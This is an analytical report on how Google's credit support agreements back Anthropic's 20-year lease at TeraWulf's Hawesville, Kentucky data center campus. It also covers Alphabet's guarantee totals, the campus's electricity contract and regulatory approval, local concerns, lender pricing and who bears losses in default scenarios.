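| Hawesville, Kentucky (TeraWulf) | Nov 2026 | 401 MW | Anthropic, 20 years | $19 billion | Rent on three leases | Payment unclear; TeraWulf can recover the cost from Anthropic | $5 billion bond planned |

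The clearest change is the tenant. Fluidstack signed the leases at all five sites through April 2026, and Anthropic signed them at Hubbard and Hawesville. This had a limited effect on Google's risk, because Epoch AI found that all five Fluidstack sites were for Anthropic's use. Alphabet's executives already looked beyond Fluidstack to the risk that the final user would fail, according to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. But a direct lease removes the possibility that Google would have to pay because Fluidstack failed for reasons of its own while Anthropic was still paying its bills.

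The evidence that Google moved from capped sums to full-term guarantees is weaker. River Bend's guarantee is broader than the three before it, but at Hubbard, Google reportedly went back to guaranteeing the minimum that lenders would accept. The length of the debt explains the pattern better than the date does. Hut 8 sold a 16.5-year bond and needed a long guarantee, while TeraWulf and Cipher needed only enough to protect the principal of their loans.

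Google has also stopped relying on warrants in the developer, though fees have not simply replaced them. It took warrants from TeraWulf and Cipher in August and September 2025. It took no TeraWulf shares at Abernathy, and at Hubbard it reportedly took a stake in the project itself. At Hawesville, TeraWulf can pass the cost of Google's support on to Anthropic. A stake in one project is a narrower reward than warrants because its value does not rise with the developer's other projects. That is better for the developer's shareholders, as TeraWulf's $1.8 billion warrant liability shows.

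Lenders meanwhile began lending far more per megawatt. Debt was between $7.7 million and $8.5 million per megawatt at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy, and about $13.3 million at both River Bend and Meridian Arc. Google supported all five projects, so its support alone cannot explain the increase. Higher construction costs, River Bend's very small equity contribution and the land purchase in Indiana may each account for some of it.

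### Alphabet's total exposure

Alphabet discloses one total for its data center guarantees but does not name the developers or tenants. The total was $6.5 billion in September 2025, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). Alphabet (2026) reported $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $43.8 billion at the end of June 2026. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) gives a total of $48.0 billion on 30 September 2026, taken from the company's third-quarter report.

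The projects in the table probably do not account for all of this. Alphabet added $26.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when Meridian Arc was the only new project in the table. Guaranteeing 15 years of rent there at River Bend's price per megawatt would have added about $12.3 billion, less than half the increase. Google may have signed the Hubbard guarantees before July, or backed projects that their developers have not announced. 张 gave a total of about ten projects and 2.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.43 gigawatts at the five Fluidstack sites.

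These totals are maximums. Alphabet treats each guarantee as a credit derivative, a contract whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. The notional amount is the most Alphabet could have to pay under the default scenarios in the contract, and it shrinks as tenants pay their rent. The fair value is an estimate of what the obligation is worth today. Alphabet records only the fair value as a liability on its balance sheet. In June the notional amount was $43.8 billion and the fair value was $815 million, or 1.9% of the notional amount. At the end of 2025 the fair value was $69 million, or 0.4% of the notional amount at that time.

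Alphabet calculates the fair value from default rates, the condition of the parties and its own rights under the contracts. Some of those inputs have no market price, so outsiders cannot check the result closely. As at Lake Mariner, Alphabet can take over a lease or, in some cases, pay to end its obligation. It can also sublet the space, and the estimate includes the value of these options.

The accounts also hint at what Google gets for its guarantees. The liability grew by $746 million in the first half of 2026, but Alphabet recorded only $77 million of losses on these contracts. When it signed new guarantees, it must have offset the other $669 million or so with something else, which could be cash or shares from developers, or an asset reflecting the business Google expects from a customer. If the full $669 million was payment, Google received a one-time fee of about 2.5% of the $26.8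 billion in exposure it added, for guarantees that can last up to 15 years.

Very little of the guaranteed amount is in effect yet. 张 reported in August that none of the guarantees had taken effect because the projects were unfinished. That was slightly out of date, since TeraWulf had met the conditions for $600 million of support at Lake Mariner in early July. Google would have owed nothing on almost all of the $43.8 billion if a tenant had failed that summer.

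The 1.9% is an average across projects that are unlikely to fail independently. Anthropic is the final user at every site in the table, so if it could not pay its bills, Google might have to honor many guarantees within months of each other. Google would then be trying to find tenants for several gigawatts of data centers at once.

People have also cited larger totals. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $27.7 billion of data center guarantees beyond the $48.0 billion but had not yet put them in place. Of this, $10.0 billion was for Crux AI, a computing venture with Blackstone in which Alphabet holds a minority stake. The remaining $17.7 billion may include Hawesville, which TeraWulf disclosed five weeks later.

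The $98.5 billion total in Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, includes $22.8 billion of guarantees for power equipment. These guarantees help suppliers order transformers, turbines and similar items for electricity that Alphabet plans to buy, so they are unrelated to a tenant's rent. They have grown from the $5.7 billion reported for the end of 2025 in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to Alphabet's annual report.

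Alphabet's capital spending was $132.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). That would bring the year's total to $195 billion to $205 billion, about four times the $48.0 billion in signed guarantees. Alphabet pays for the capital spending this year, while the guarantees cost it cash only if a tenant defaults. Over those nine months, capital spending exceeded the cash from Alphabet's operations by about $4.8 billion, so guaranteeing someone else's loan was easier than paying for another building.

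### What lenders charge without Google

Cipher has also borrowed against a lease with a tenant that needs no guarantor. In June 2026 it was selling $810 million of junk bonds to finish Stingray, a 100-megawatt data center in West Texas that Amazon will lease for 15 years. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the yield at about 6.25%, the same as at Meridian Arc two months earlier. Lenders therefore seem to have considered Fluidstack's rent, with Google's support, about as safe as Amazon's. The two projects differ in size and developer, so the match may be partly luck. Amazon's lease was not enough to make Stingray's bonds investment grade.

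Hut 8 provides a closer comparison, because it sold two very similar bonds six weeks apart. In June 2026, it closed a $4.25 billion sale of 6.129% notes for Beacon Point, a campus in Texas (Hut 8, 2026). As at River Bend, the notes mature in 2042, Hut 8 repays them gradually, and the tenant has a 15-year triple-net lease. Hut 8 has not named the tenant, but Converge Digest reported that it is rated AA- or higher. The lease is worth at least $9.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

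The Beacon Point notes pay 0.063 percentage points less interest than River Bend's, or about $2 million less a year on $3.25 billion. Moody's rated them Baa2, one step above River Bend's BBB-. Some of that small interest gap may reflect investors being more comfortable with Hut 8 the second time, rather than the difference between the tenants. With Google backing its whole lease, Fluidstack was nearly as good a tenant to lenders as a company with an excellent rating of its own. The comparison covers only interest, and whatever Google received for its guarantee at River Bend would be an extra cost.

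None of these bonds shows what lenders would charge if the tenant had neither a strong rating nor a guarantor, so the best evidence is a loan for Anthropic's computers. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of systems built on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Anthropic will lease the systems for five years. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt but not the remaining $4.5 billion. Epoch AI reported that the largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the unguaranteed portion pays 8.5%.

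The gap of 2.75 points overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because investors in the unsupported portion are also repaid last in a default. Chips also lose value faster than buildings, so lenders to a data center might ask for a smaller premium. But investors put $4.5 billion into debt that depends on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of its computers, so by mid-2026 Anthropic could borrow at least part of what it needed without a guarantor, at a higher interest rate.

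## January to October 2026: the Kentucky site, the Anthropic lease and its first funding

TeraWulf bought the Hawesville site in February 2026, leased the planned campus to Anthropic in July and won state approval for its electricity contract in August. It did this before announcing Google's support or raising the main construction debt, relying on its own cash, a short-term loan and a sale of shares.

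### The smelter and its power lines

Century Aluminum ran a smelter at Hawesville, on the Ohio River in western Kentucky, until 2022. Aluminum smelters pass a very large electric current through dissolved ore day and night, so they need a far bigger power connection than most factories. Century sold the site to TeraWulf on 2 February 2026 and is building its next smelter in Oklahoma, according to its *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026).

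Construction & Demolition Recycling, citing Century's filing, reported that TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash and gave Century 6.8% of Raylan Data Holdings, the subsidiary developing the campus. The stake is "non-dilutive", which normally means it stays at 6.8% even if TeraWulf puts in more capital. Data Center Frontier gives a total cost of about $301.9 million, including the stake and transaction costs, so TeraWulf valued the stake at roughly $100 million. Through the stake, Century will share in any profit on the Anthropic lease.

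The site covers about 750 acres, and TeraWulf can build on more than 250 of them. It came with a working substation and five 161-kilovolt transmission lines. The site is a former metals plant, and the sale contract has terms on environmental liabilities, demolition and cleanup.

The Hawesville site already had power lines, a substation and large transformers, and much of their capacity had been idle since the smelter closed. On undeveloped land, a project of this size has to wait for the utility to study whether the grid can carry the extra load, and for that equipment to be delivered and built. TeraWulf's electricity contract allows it up to 482 megawatts, about what the smelter used.

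TeraWulf expects to wait longer for power at its other Kentucky site, the Muskie campus, than at Hawesville. It bought Muskie in May 2026, but the local utility must first build a 345-kilovolt substation. On the August earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Prager said he expected service to begin in the fourth quarter of 2028, about two and a half years after the purchase. At Hawesville, TeraWulf plans to hand over the first finished data halls within two years of buying the land.

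In May, TeraWulf (2026) described the site as having "immediate access" to 480 megawatts of grid power, but the state had not yet approved its contract to buy that power.

### What the electricity contract requires

TeraWulf signed the contract on 20 March 2026 with two utility cooperatives, which their customers own. Big Rivers Electric Corporation owns power plants and transmission lines, and Kenergy sells power to homes and businesses in the area. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026) explains the terms and includes the contract.

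Big Rivers will buy power for TeraWulf on the market run by MISO, the regional grid operator, and charge TeraWulf what it pays, so TeraWulf bears any price increase. Big Rivers will not use the plants that serve its other customers. If the site needs new transmission equipment, TeraWulf must deposit the estimated cost in advance and pay any shortfall later.

TeraWulf will pay Big Rivers more than $15 million a year and Kenergy more than $1 million, on top of the cost of the power. TeraWulf's transmission charges will bring Big Rivers another $10 million or more a year. Big Rivers has lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter closed.

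TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on the site's electricity bill to raise about $7 million a year, which implies an annual bill of about $233 million, or about $55 per megawatt-hour at full load. The bill equals about a quarter of the average annual rent, so it matters a great deal whether the landlord or the tenant pays it.

Tenants of large data centers commonly pay for their own electricity, and Fluidstack probably does at Lake Mariner. For the first two buildings there, TeraWulf allowed about $55 million a year for operating expenses, property taxes and insurance. The buildings need more than 200 megawatts, and at the Hawesville price that sum would not cover their electricity. If Anthropic's lease works the same way, Anthropic will bear most of the risk of rising power prices.

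Lenders will still care about the power contract, because Anthropic will not pay for halls without power. The cooperatives can cut off service on ten days' notice if TeraWulf misses a payment. TeraWulf must post collateral of twice its highest expected monthly bill, or roughly $40 million at full load, and separately cover the cost of reserving generating capacity. The contract initially runs for 15 years and can be extended five years at a time, so it will need at least one extension to last as long as Anthropic's 20-year lease.

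At the most severe level of grid emergency, the cooperatives can cut power to the campus before homes and most businesses. Only customers on interruptible rates, who have accepted the risk of being cut off, would lose power sooner. TeraWulf plans to install backup generators.

### The regulatory case and local objections

Big Rivers filed the contract with the Kentucky Public Service Commission in April. The commission opened case 2026-00115 and in May suspended the contract for up to five months while it investigated. TeraWulf asked for a decision by 27 July, warning that delay could affect the project's financing and construction (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2026). The commission approved the contract on 21 August, more than six weeks after TeraWulf announced the lease with Anthropic.

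At a public meeting at Hancock County High School on 27 July, residents raised concerns about electricity bills, air pollution, noise and water use, as reported in WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf’s Hancock County data center* (2026).

One speaker, Gary Elder, had worked at the smelter for 40 years and feared that data centers would push up electricity bills. TeraWulf replied that residents would pay none of the cost of powering the campus. The commission found that the contract gave customers "adequate protections", including some that apply if TeraWulf uses much less power than planned (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*).

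That last protection matters locally because Big Rivers' customers still owe money from the previous time it lost customers this large. When Century's smelters left its system, Big Rivers had to recover some of the resulting costs from its other customers. TeraWulf's payments could help cover those costs. If Big Rivers earns more than a set margin, 60% of the excess goes toward them and 40% toward bill credits for customers.

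TeraWulf's answer is persuasive on the direct cost of serving the campus but does not fully address Elder's concern. A lawyer with an environmental group warned that customers might have to pay for regional transmission needed to serve the data center. MISO divides the cost of some large lines among many utilities, and TeraWulf's deposits cover only the equipment needed for its own service. A new 482-megawatt buyer could also raise market prices across the region, which the contract cannot prevent.

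TeraWulf compared the campus's water use with that of the smelter, which used 550,000 gallons a day. The campus's cooling system recirculates its water, and TeraWulf said it would take none from the Ohio River or, for operations, from the municipal drinking supply. But the company described its state water authorization only as at or below the smelter's limit, so the permit may not require it to use much less.

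The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the electricity contract before TeraWulf had finished its noise assessment and air modeling. TeraWulf said the campus would not have smokestack-scale industrial emissions or round-the-clock trucking. The commission ordered the company to file the two studies within 30 days of completing them, according to the docket in *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026).

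The smelter employed about 600 people. TeraWulf expects to have about 95 permanent employees at the campus, including 56 operators and relief operators, and said Anthropic might need up to the same number. Even with both, the campus would have less than a third as many jobs as the smelter did.

TeraWulf also forecast 800 to 1,000 construction jobs. That may be low, because its technology chief said in August that Lake Mariner would need about 1,000 electricians alone at peak construction.

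The county's strongest financial argument for the project is tax revenue. TeraWulf estimated more than $15 million in local property taxes in the first full year, plus the $7 million school tax on electricity and about $14 million in state sales tax. Those three taxes total about $36 million a year, or $720 million over 20 years if they stay level. TeraWulf also forecast more than $1 billion in state and local taxes over 20 years. The rest would have to come from growth in the three taxes or from state property and income taxes, which TeraWulf called harder to estimate.

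Property tax will depend partly on the value of Anthropic's $10 billion of computers, and that value will fall unless Anthropic replaces them. The commission counted the possible tax revenue in the project's favor but described it as "not guaranteed".

Johnny Roberts, the county's top elected official, supported the project and praised TeraWulf's openness. Elder later told Niemeyer that the project "might not be a bad thing" because of the tax revenue, but added, "We haven't seen the bad yet."

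While the case was open, Governor Andy Beshear signed an executive order on 6 August requiring data center operators to pay for their own electricity, protect air and water, pay their share of taxes and engage with local communities. TeraWulf filed its energy plan eight days later and argued that its contract already met the order's requirements. Local governments elsewhere in Kentucky had begun to impose moratoriums on data centers, and leading lawmakers were questioning the tax incentives the state had approved a year earlier.

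### The lease of 6 July and what the rent comes to

TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease on 6 July 2026. It covers about 401 megawatts of critical IT load for 20 years and should bring in about $19 billion. Anthropic can extend it twice, by five years each time, which would raise the total to about $33 billion (TeraWulf). Bondholders cannot count on the extra $14 billion, because Anthropic may choose not to extend.

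Anthropic's rent will average $950 million a year ($19 billion over 20 years), or about $2.4 million per megawatt. Cooley valued the three Fluidstack leases at Lake Mariner at $6.7 billion over ten years for more than 360 megawatts, or about $1.9 million per megawatt a year. On those figures, Anthropic will pay about 27% more per megawatt than Fluidstack.

Much of that difference comes from the length of the leases. Rent rises over time, so a 20-year average includes expensive later years that a ten-year lease does not have.

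The extensions would add $14 billion over ten years, or an average of $1.4 billion a year, compared with $950 million a year over the first 20. If the rent rises by the same percentage every year for all 30 years, these totals imply an annual increase of about 2.7%. Because TeraWulf rounded both totals, the annual increase could be anywhere from about 2% to 3.4%.

If rent rises 2.7% a year, it would be about $730 million in the first full year and about $1.2 billion in the twentieth. Over the first ten years, annual rent would average about $2.1 million per megawatt, only about 10% more than at Lake Mariner.

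| | Hawesville | Lake Mariner |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Anthropic | Fluidstack |
| Lease term | 20 years | 10 years |
| Contracted revenue | $19 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Critical IT load | 401 MW | more than 360 MW |
| Average rent per year | $950 million | $670 million |
| Average rent per megawatt per year | $2.4 million | $1.9 million |
| The same, first ten years only | about $2.1 million (estimate) | $1.9 million |

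The Lake Mariner figures come from the original leases. TeraWulf said in August that it had amended some of them, adding capacity and charging more rent for changes Fluidstack had requested, so the remaining gap may be smaller than 10%.

The $730 million estimate is for a year in which Anthropic rents the whole campus, so the first payments will be lower. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said which chips it would install. It already used chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

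### The unnamed supporter

TeraWulf said only, in its July announcement, that the lease "is expected to be supported by an investment-grade credit". It did not name Google or anyone else, and the word "expected" suggests that it did not yet have a signed guarantee.

AskFuzz's *TeraWulf signs $19B AI data center deal with Anthropic* (2026) cited The Wall Street Journal as saying that the deal rested on Anthropic's own "strong investment-grade credit rating". This was almost certainly a misreading, because Anthropic still had no such rating in November. Data Center Frontier took the announcement to mean that Anthropic's payments would receive outside support, which they later did.

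Google was already the most likely supporter because it had backed Fluidstack's leases and Anthropic had been asking it for similar help. Prager still named no supporter for Hawesville in his opening remarks on the August earnings call, though he mentioned Google's support for Lake Mariner.

### A bridge loan, new shares and a plan to borrow $3.5 billion

TeraWulf bought the site with cash and arranged its first loan for the project on 13 March 2026, almost four months before it announced a tenant. TeraWulf's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a bridge loan of up to $500 million, which the company could draw in stages and had to repay within 364 days. It could choose an interest rate of 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending.

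Justified DataPower, the TeraWulf subsidiary that owned the land, guaranteed the loan to Raylan Data. Raylan Data had no rent to offer as security, so the lenders also placed conditions on its parent, TeraWulf. The two companies had to keep $100 million in cash or other available funds, and TeraWulf accepted limits on new borrowing and asset sales.

TeraWulf hardly used the loan. According to its accounts, it borrowed $100 million in short-term debt in the first quarter, evidently from this facility, and repaid it by the end of June. It paid $7.25 million in fees and recorded a $7.1 million loss when it retired debt in the second quarter. Companies record such a loss when they write off loan fees early, so TeraWulf had probably closed the whole facility. In July, Data Center Frontier still listed the facility as financing that TeraWulf had arranged for Hawesville.

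TeraWulf raised far more by selling new shares, about $1.2 billion after costs between April and June. The number of shares outstanding rose by about 74 million, or 17%. Some of those shares went to employees and others, so investors must have paid an average of at least $16.60 per share.

Selling shares suited a project that had no tenant yet, because TeraWulf never has to repay the money or pay interest on it. The new shares diluted existing shareholders' stakes. The parent company could spend the money on any of its projects, and it spent about $1.4 billion on buildings and equipment across all of them in the first half of the year.

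TeraWulf needed a large loan for Hawesville even though it still had $3.0 billion in cash at the end of June. It also had two large buildings to finish at Lake Mariner, and the buyers of its Abernathy stake are due to pay in three installments through April 2027.

Four days after TeraWulf announced the lease, Oladimeji, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking about $3.5 billion in debt to build the campus. Morgan Stanley, which had also arranged the bridge loan, was expected to lead the financing, which would probably include some high-yield bonds. TeraWulf had estimated that the buildings and site infrastructure would cost $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion, so the debt would have covered at least 87% of that cost.

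The proposed debt came to about $8.7 million per megawatt, slightly more than at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy, but far less than the $13.3 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc. At Lake Mariner's 7.75% rate, interest would have been about $271 million a year. The estimated first full year's rent of $730 million would cover that 2.7 times, before running costs and repaying the principal.

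In July, however, TeraWulf could show lenders a signed lease but neither an approved electricity contract nor a named guarantor.

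## 4 November 2026: what Google agreed to

On 4 November 2026 TeraWulf named Google as its guarantor. Google had signed three credit support agreements, one for each building that Anthropic will rent at Hawesville. Kentucky's utility regulator had approved the electricity contract in August, so TeraWulf now had both the approval and the credit support it had lacked when it first looked for lenders in July.

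If Anthropic stops paying rent after a building is finished but before Anthropic has a strong credit rating of its own, Google must take over the lease or, under some conditions, pay to end it. Google did not agree to help finish the buildings or to repay TeraWulf's debt. *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, wrongly described the deal as a promise to cover TeraWulf's loan payments. If TeraWulf missed a bond payment while Anthropic was paying its rent, Google would owe nothing.

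### The five signatories

Google, Anthropic, TeraWulf and two TeraWulf subsidiaries signed the agreements, 智东西 reported. Anthropic will owe rent to its landlord, Raylan Data, which is one of the two subsidiaries. Raylan Data is a subsidiary of another TeraWulf company, Raylan Finance, according to TeraWulf's March filing about its bridge loan. The other subsidiary that signed, Justified DataPower, owned the land at the time of that loan.

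Google could one day replace Anthropic as tenant and would then need both the landlord and the landowner to honor the lease, which is presumably why both subsidiaries signed. Anthropic's consent also matters because the agreements let another company take over its lease.

In July, TeraWulf had announced a single 20-year lease for the whole campus. By November, each building apparently had its own lease and its own guarantee. It is unclear whether missing the rent on one lease would put Anthropic in default on all three.

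### When support begins

Google's support for each building takes effect when rent begins on that building's last data hall. 智东西 and Moadel both describe a separate start for each building or lease, and Google's support at Lake Mariner works that way. Faisal wrote less precisely that the support starts "once the last data hall is running", which could also mean the last hall on the campus.

In July, TeraWulf expected to open the first halls in the second half of 2027 and the full 401 megawatts by early 2028. By November, it planned to deliver the halls between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. This may be the same plan stated more precisely, but under the November schedule the last building, and Google's support for it, could come a few months later.

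Anthropic will pay some rent before Google's support begins, an estimated $30 million per building. The estimate assumes that the three buildings are the same size and that each has four equal halls that open a month apart. If the campus brings in about $730 million in its first full year, as the lease totals imply, each hall brings in about $5 million a month. Before a building's fourth hall opened, Anthropic would pay three months' rent on the first hall, two on the second and one on the third.

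That is a small sum, but a default in those months would cost TeraWulf far more than the missing rent. Google would owe nothing on a nearly finished building that TeraWulf had paid for largely with borrowed money.

### If Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic misses a payment or goes bankrupt, Google has to act once it receives the notice the agreements require. According to 智东西, Google can pay the rent due and take Anthropic's place as tenant. Under certain conditions, it can instead pay a termination fee and then has the right to take equity in Raylan.

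Google has the same two options at Lake Mariner, where it can choose the fee only if six years have passed or the tenant has installed equipment for less than half of the agreed power. It is unclear whether those conditions, or Lake Mariner's 30-day period for checking the facts, also apply at Hawesville.

The conditions matter to TeraWulf's shareholders. If Google takes over the lease, TeraWulf keeps its building and replaces an insolvent tenant with one that S&P rates AA+ and Moody's rates Aa2. If Google pays the fee, the money should go to the lenders, as it would at Lake Mariner, but TeraWulf loses its tenant and part of its ownership of the campus.

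At Lake Mariner, Google's share of the project company would equal the fee divided by the cost of developing the property. Moadel put TeraWulf's estimated cost of developing Hawesville at $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion. If the same formula applied there, a hypothetical $4 billion in fees on a $4.5 billion campus would give Google 89% of Raylan. Century Aluminum's 6.8% stake should not shrink, so TeraWulf might keep only about 4%. Any fee large enough to repay most of the debt would have a similar effect.

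Google has taken no warrants in TeraWulf this time, but it could still become an owner of the campus after a default. Faisal's description of Google as lending its balance sheet "rather than taking equity" is therefore true only while Anthropic pays.

### Who pays Google, and when its support ends

Faisal reported that Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the guarantee. Finance chief Patrick Fleury said TeraWulf can recover the cost, which is consistent with Faisal's report if TeraWulf pays a share and Anthropic later reimburses it.

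It is unclear how much Google charges for the backstop, or whether it charges once or every year. A fee of 1% a year on $5 billion of debt would be $50 million, or about 7% of the rent in the first full year. Unlike the Lake Mariner deal, this one gives Google no warrants, so it does not dilute TeraWulf's shareholders.

Google's support ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028, according to Faisal. If the fee is annual and stops at the same time, Anthropic has a reason to seek the rating early.

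How long Google's support lasts depends heavily on what counts as "strong". If Anthropic needs A-, three steps above the investment-grade minimum, getting there could take years longer, and Google's support would last years longer too. Fleury used nearly the same phrase for Google's own backing, "strong investment-grade credit support", but Google is rated AA+, five steps above A-, so we can't tell from the phrase what rating Anthropic needs. It is also unclear how many rating firms would have to agree.

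### Whether Google's liability has a cap

No report on the agreements establishes whether Google's liability has a dollar limit. TeraWulf gave sums when it announced the guarantees for Lake Mariner and Abernathy. For Hawesville, 智东西 gives no sum. *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026), from the Chinese newswire 财联社, reported that Google would cover part of Anthropic's obligations but did not give an amount.

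The arrangement is most likely the same as at Lake Mariner, where a schedule caps the termination fee but there appears to be no cap on the rent if Google takes over the lease. "Part" of the obligations could then refer to the capped fee, or could mean that Google's support starts late and can end early.

Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that Google's guarantee covers less than the full $19 billion of rent. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $17.7 billion of guarantees that were not yet in place, excluding Crux AI. If that total includes Hawesville, Google could owe at most $17.7 billion there.

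The early end date limits how long Google is at risk, but not how much it could owe after a default. If Google's support lasted only six months at full rent, Anthropic would owe about $365 million in that time. But if Anthropic defaulted during those six months and Google had to take over the leases, Google would be responsible for nearly 20 years of rent.

### What the $19 billion measures

The $19 billion is contracted revenue. Google has not guaranteed that sum outright, and TeraWulf has not borrowed it. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026) made the second point plainly, but Moadel's opening summary refers to a "$19 billion Anthropic lease guarantee". TeraWulf plans to borrow about $5 billion.

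The rent is also worth much less than $19 billion today, because most of it arrives in the 2030s and 2040s. If the first full year's rent is $730 million and rent rises 2.7% a year, an investor seeking a 7% annual return would pay about $9.5 billion for all 20 years of rent on the day full rent began. TeraWulf would still have to cover its running costs, interest and debt repayments from that.

### Who bears the loss in four cases

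The cases below assume that TeraWulf delivers the last hall by mid-2028, as planned.

| Case | Google's support | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fails during construction | Not in force for unfinished buildings | TeraWulf's shareholders, then its lenders |
| Anthropic fails in 2029 without the required rating | In force for all three buildings | Mainly Google, and TeraWulf's shareholders if Google pays the fee |
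| Anthropic gains the rating before the last hall opens | Ends early or never begins | No loss yet, but TeraWulf and its lenders carry the risk |
| Anthropic gains the rating, support ends, and it later fails | Ended | TeraWulf's shareholders, then its lenders |

*Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus* (Obando, 2026) reported that work at the site had already begun when TeraWulf announced the guarantee. TeraWulf is therefore spending money that Google's promise does not yet protect. It plans to put about $1 billion of its own money into the project alongside the bonds. If Anthropic failed after TeraWulf had spent the full $6 billion, and the lenders could recover only $3.5 billion by selling the site or finding another tenant, TeraWulf would lose its $1 billion and the bondholders would lose $1.5 billion. Fluor's contract covers the building work and would not provide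 a new tenant.

After a failure late in construction, Google would be responsible only for the buildings that were fully open. If two of three equal buildings were open, Google would owe about $490 million of rent a year. Interest on $5 billion at an assumed 7% would be $350 million a year, so the project might keep paying its lenders while TeraWulf finished the third building and looked for a tenant. It is unclear whether Google could also choose to take the unfinished building if it needed the space.

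By 2029 TeraWulf would be in a much better position. All three guarantees would be in force, and if Lake Mariner's six-year rule applied, Google would generally have to take over the leases. Google would then owe about $750 million in the following year and about $18 billion over the rest of the term.

Google's actual loss would be smaller, because it could use the 401 megawatts of data center space. If the space were worth only 70% of the rent to Google or to a subtenant, Google would lose about $225 million in the first year. TeraWulf and its lenders would mainly face a delay while Google checked the claim. If the agreements let Google pay the fee instead, TeraWulf's shareholders could lose most of the campus.

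Anthropic's accounts show why lenders want cover for this case. 金融界, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, but its spending on chips, power and infrastructure rose 77%, to $9.9 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic has also committed $895.4 billion to computing, infrastructure and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Hawesville's rent is only about 2% of that total, so it is unlikely to cause Anthropic to fail. If Anthropic did fail, it would more likely be because it could not meet its commitments as a whole, and Google would then face claims at other sites too.

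The third case is close to what TeraWulf expects. It plans to finish the campus in the first half of 2028 and expects Anthropic to meet the rating condition in the same year. Suppose the buildings open in January, March and June, and Anthropic gains the rating on 1 February, so that the three months end on 1 May. Google would support the first building for about four months and the second for about two, and would never support the third.

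That is the natural reading of the reported terms, but it is unclear whether the rating can release Google from a guarantee that has not yet started, or whether Google would keep a fee for support it never had to provide. If Anthropic gained the rating in 2027, before any building opened, Google might never be at risk.

The guarantee would still have been useful to lenders, because they do not know when they buy the bonds whether Anthropic will gain the rating, and Google's support lasts longest if it does not. They have less protection if Anthropic gains the rating and then declines. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that TeraWulf structured the bond sale around the expectation that Anthropic will gain an investment-grade rating soon. Bondholders can therefore expect to rely on Anthropic's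 own credit for much of the life of the bonds. At River Bend, by contrast, Google backs Fluidstack's lease for its full 15 years.

In the fourth case, Anthropic loses its strong rating after Google's support has ended. None of the reported terms would restore that support after a downgrade, though the agreements could contain such a term. TeraWulf would have to find another tenant, probably at a bad time for the industry, and its shareholders would bear any shortfall first.

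TeraWulf could also claim against Anthropic, but US bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for the remainder of a broken lease. The limit is the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. If Anthropic failed in mid-2033 with 15 years left, TeraWulf could claim about $1.9 billion of the remaining $15 billion or so, plus any overdue rent. It would probably receive only part of that, because Anthropic's other creditors would have claims too. The limit generally does not apply to claims against a solvent guarantor, so losing Google's support would reduce the amount TeraWulf could claim.

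### How the shares moved

TeraWulf's shares closed at $11.70 on 4 November, down 6.6%, 智东西 reported. The fall cut the company's market value by about $410 million, to about $5.84 billion.

When Moadel compared similar companies early that afternoon, TeraWulf was down 4%, IREN 9% and Cipher, the developer of Barber Lake, 18%. Moadel suggested that Google's support might be limiting TeraWulf's fall, but location alone could explain the difference. The governor-elect of Texas had pledged a moratorium on data centers, and Moadel reported that Cipher and IREN had their entire development pipelines there. TeraWulf's main projects are in New York and Kentucky, and it had agreed in July to sell its stake in Abernathy, Texas.

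Investors had also known since July that TeraWulf expected an investment-grade company to support the lease, and Google was the obvious candidate, so the news was only partly new. Because TeraWulf announced the Fluor contract on the same day, even a price change specific to TeraWulf could reflect more than the guarantee.

The benefit is even harder to detect because it is probably small. If Google's support cut the interest rate on $5 billion of bonds by one percentage point for five years, TeraWulf would save $250 million before paying for the guarantee, or about 4% of its market value. If investors already thought there was an 80% chance of such support, the announcement should add only a fifth of that, about $50 million, or less than 1% of market value. The shares moved by several times as much that day for other reasons.

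Comparing share prices over a longer period would not isolate the effect either. In April, TeraWulf sold 54.5 million shares at $19 each, partly to pay for Hawesville. The November close was 38% below that price, even though the company had since gained a tenant, a power contract and a guarantor for the site.

The debt market is a better place to look, because a backstop is meant to reduce what lenders charge. Bloomberg reported that orders for TeraWulf's first Google-backed bond came to more than three times the amount on sale. This shows that the bond was attractive at its price, but not what the price would have been without Google's backing.

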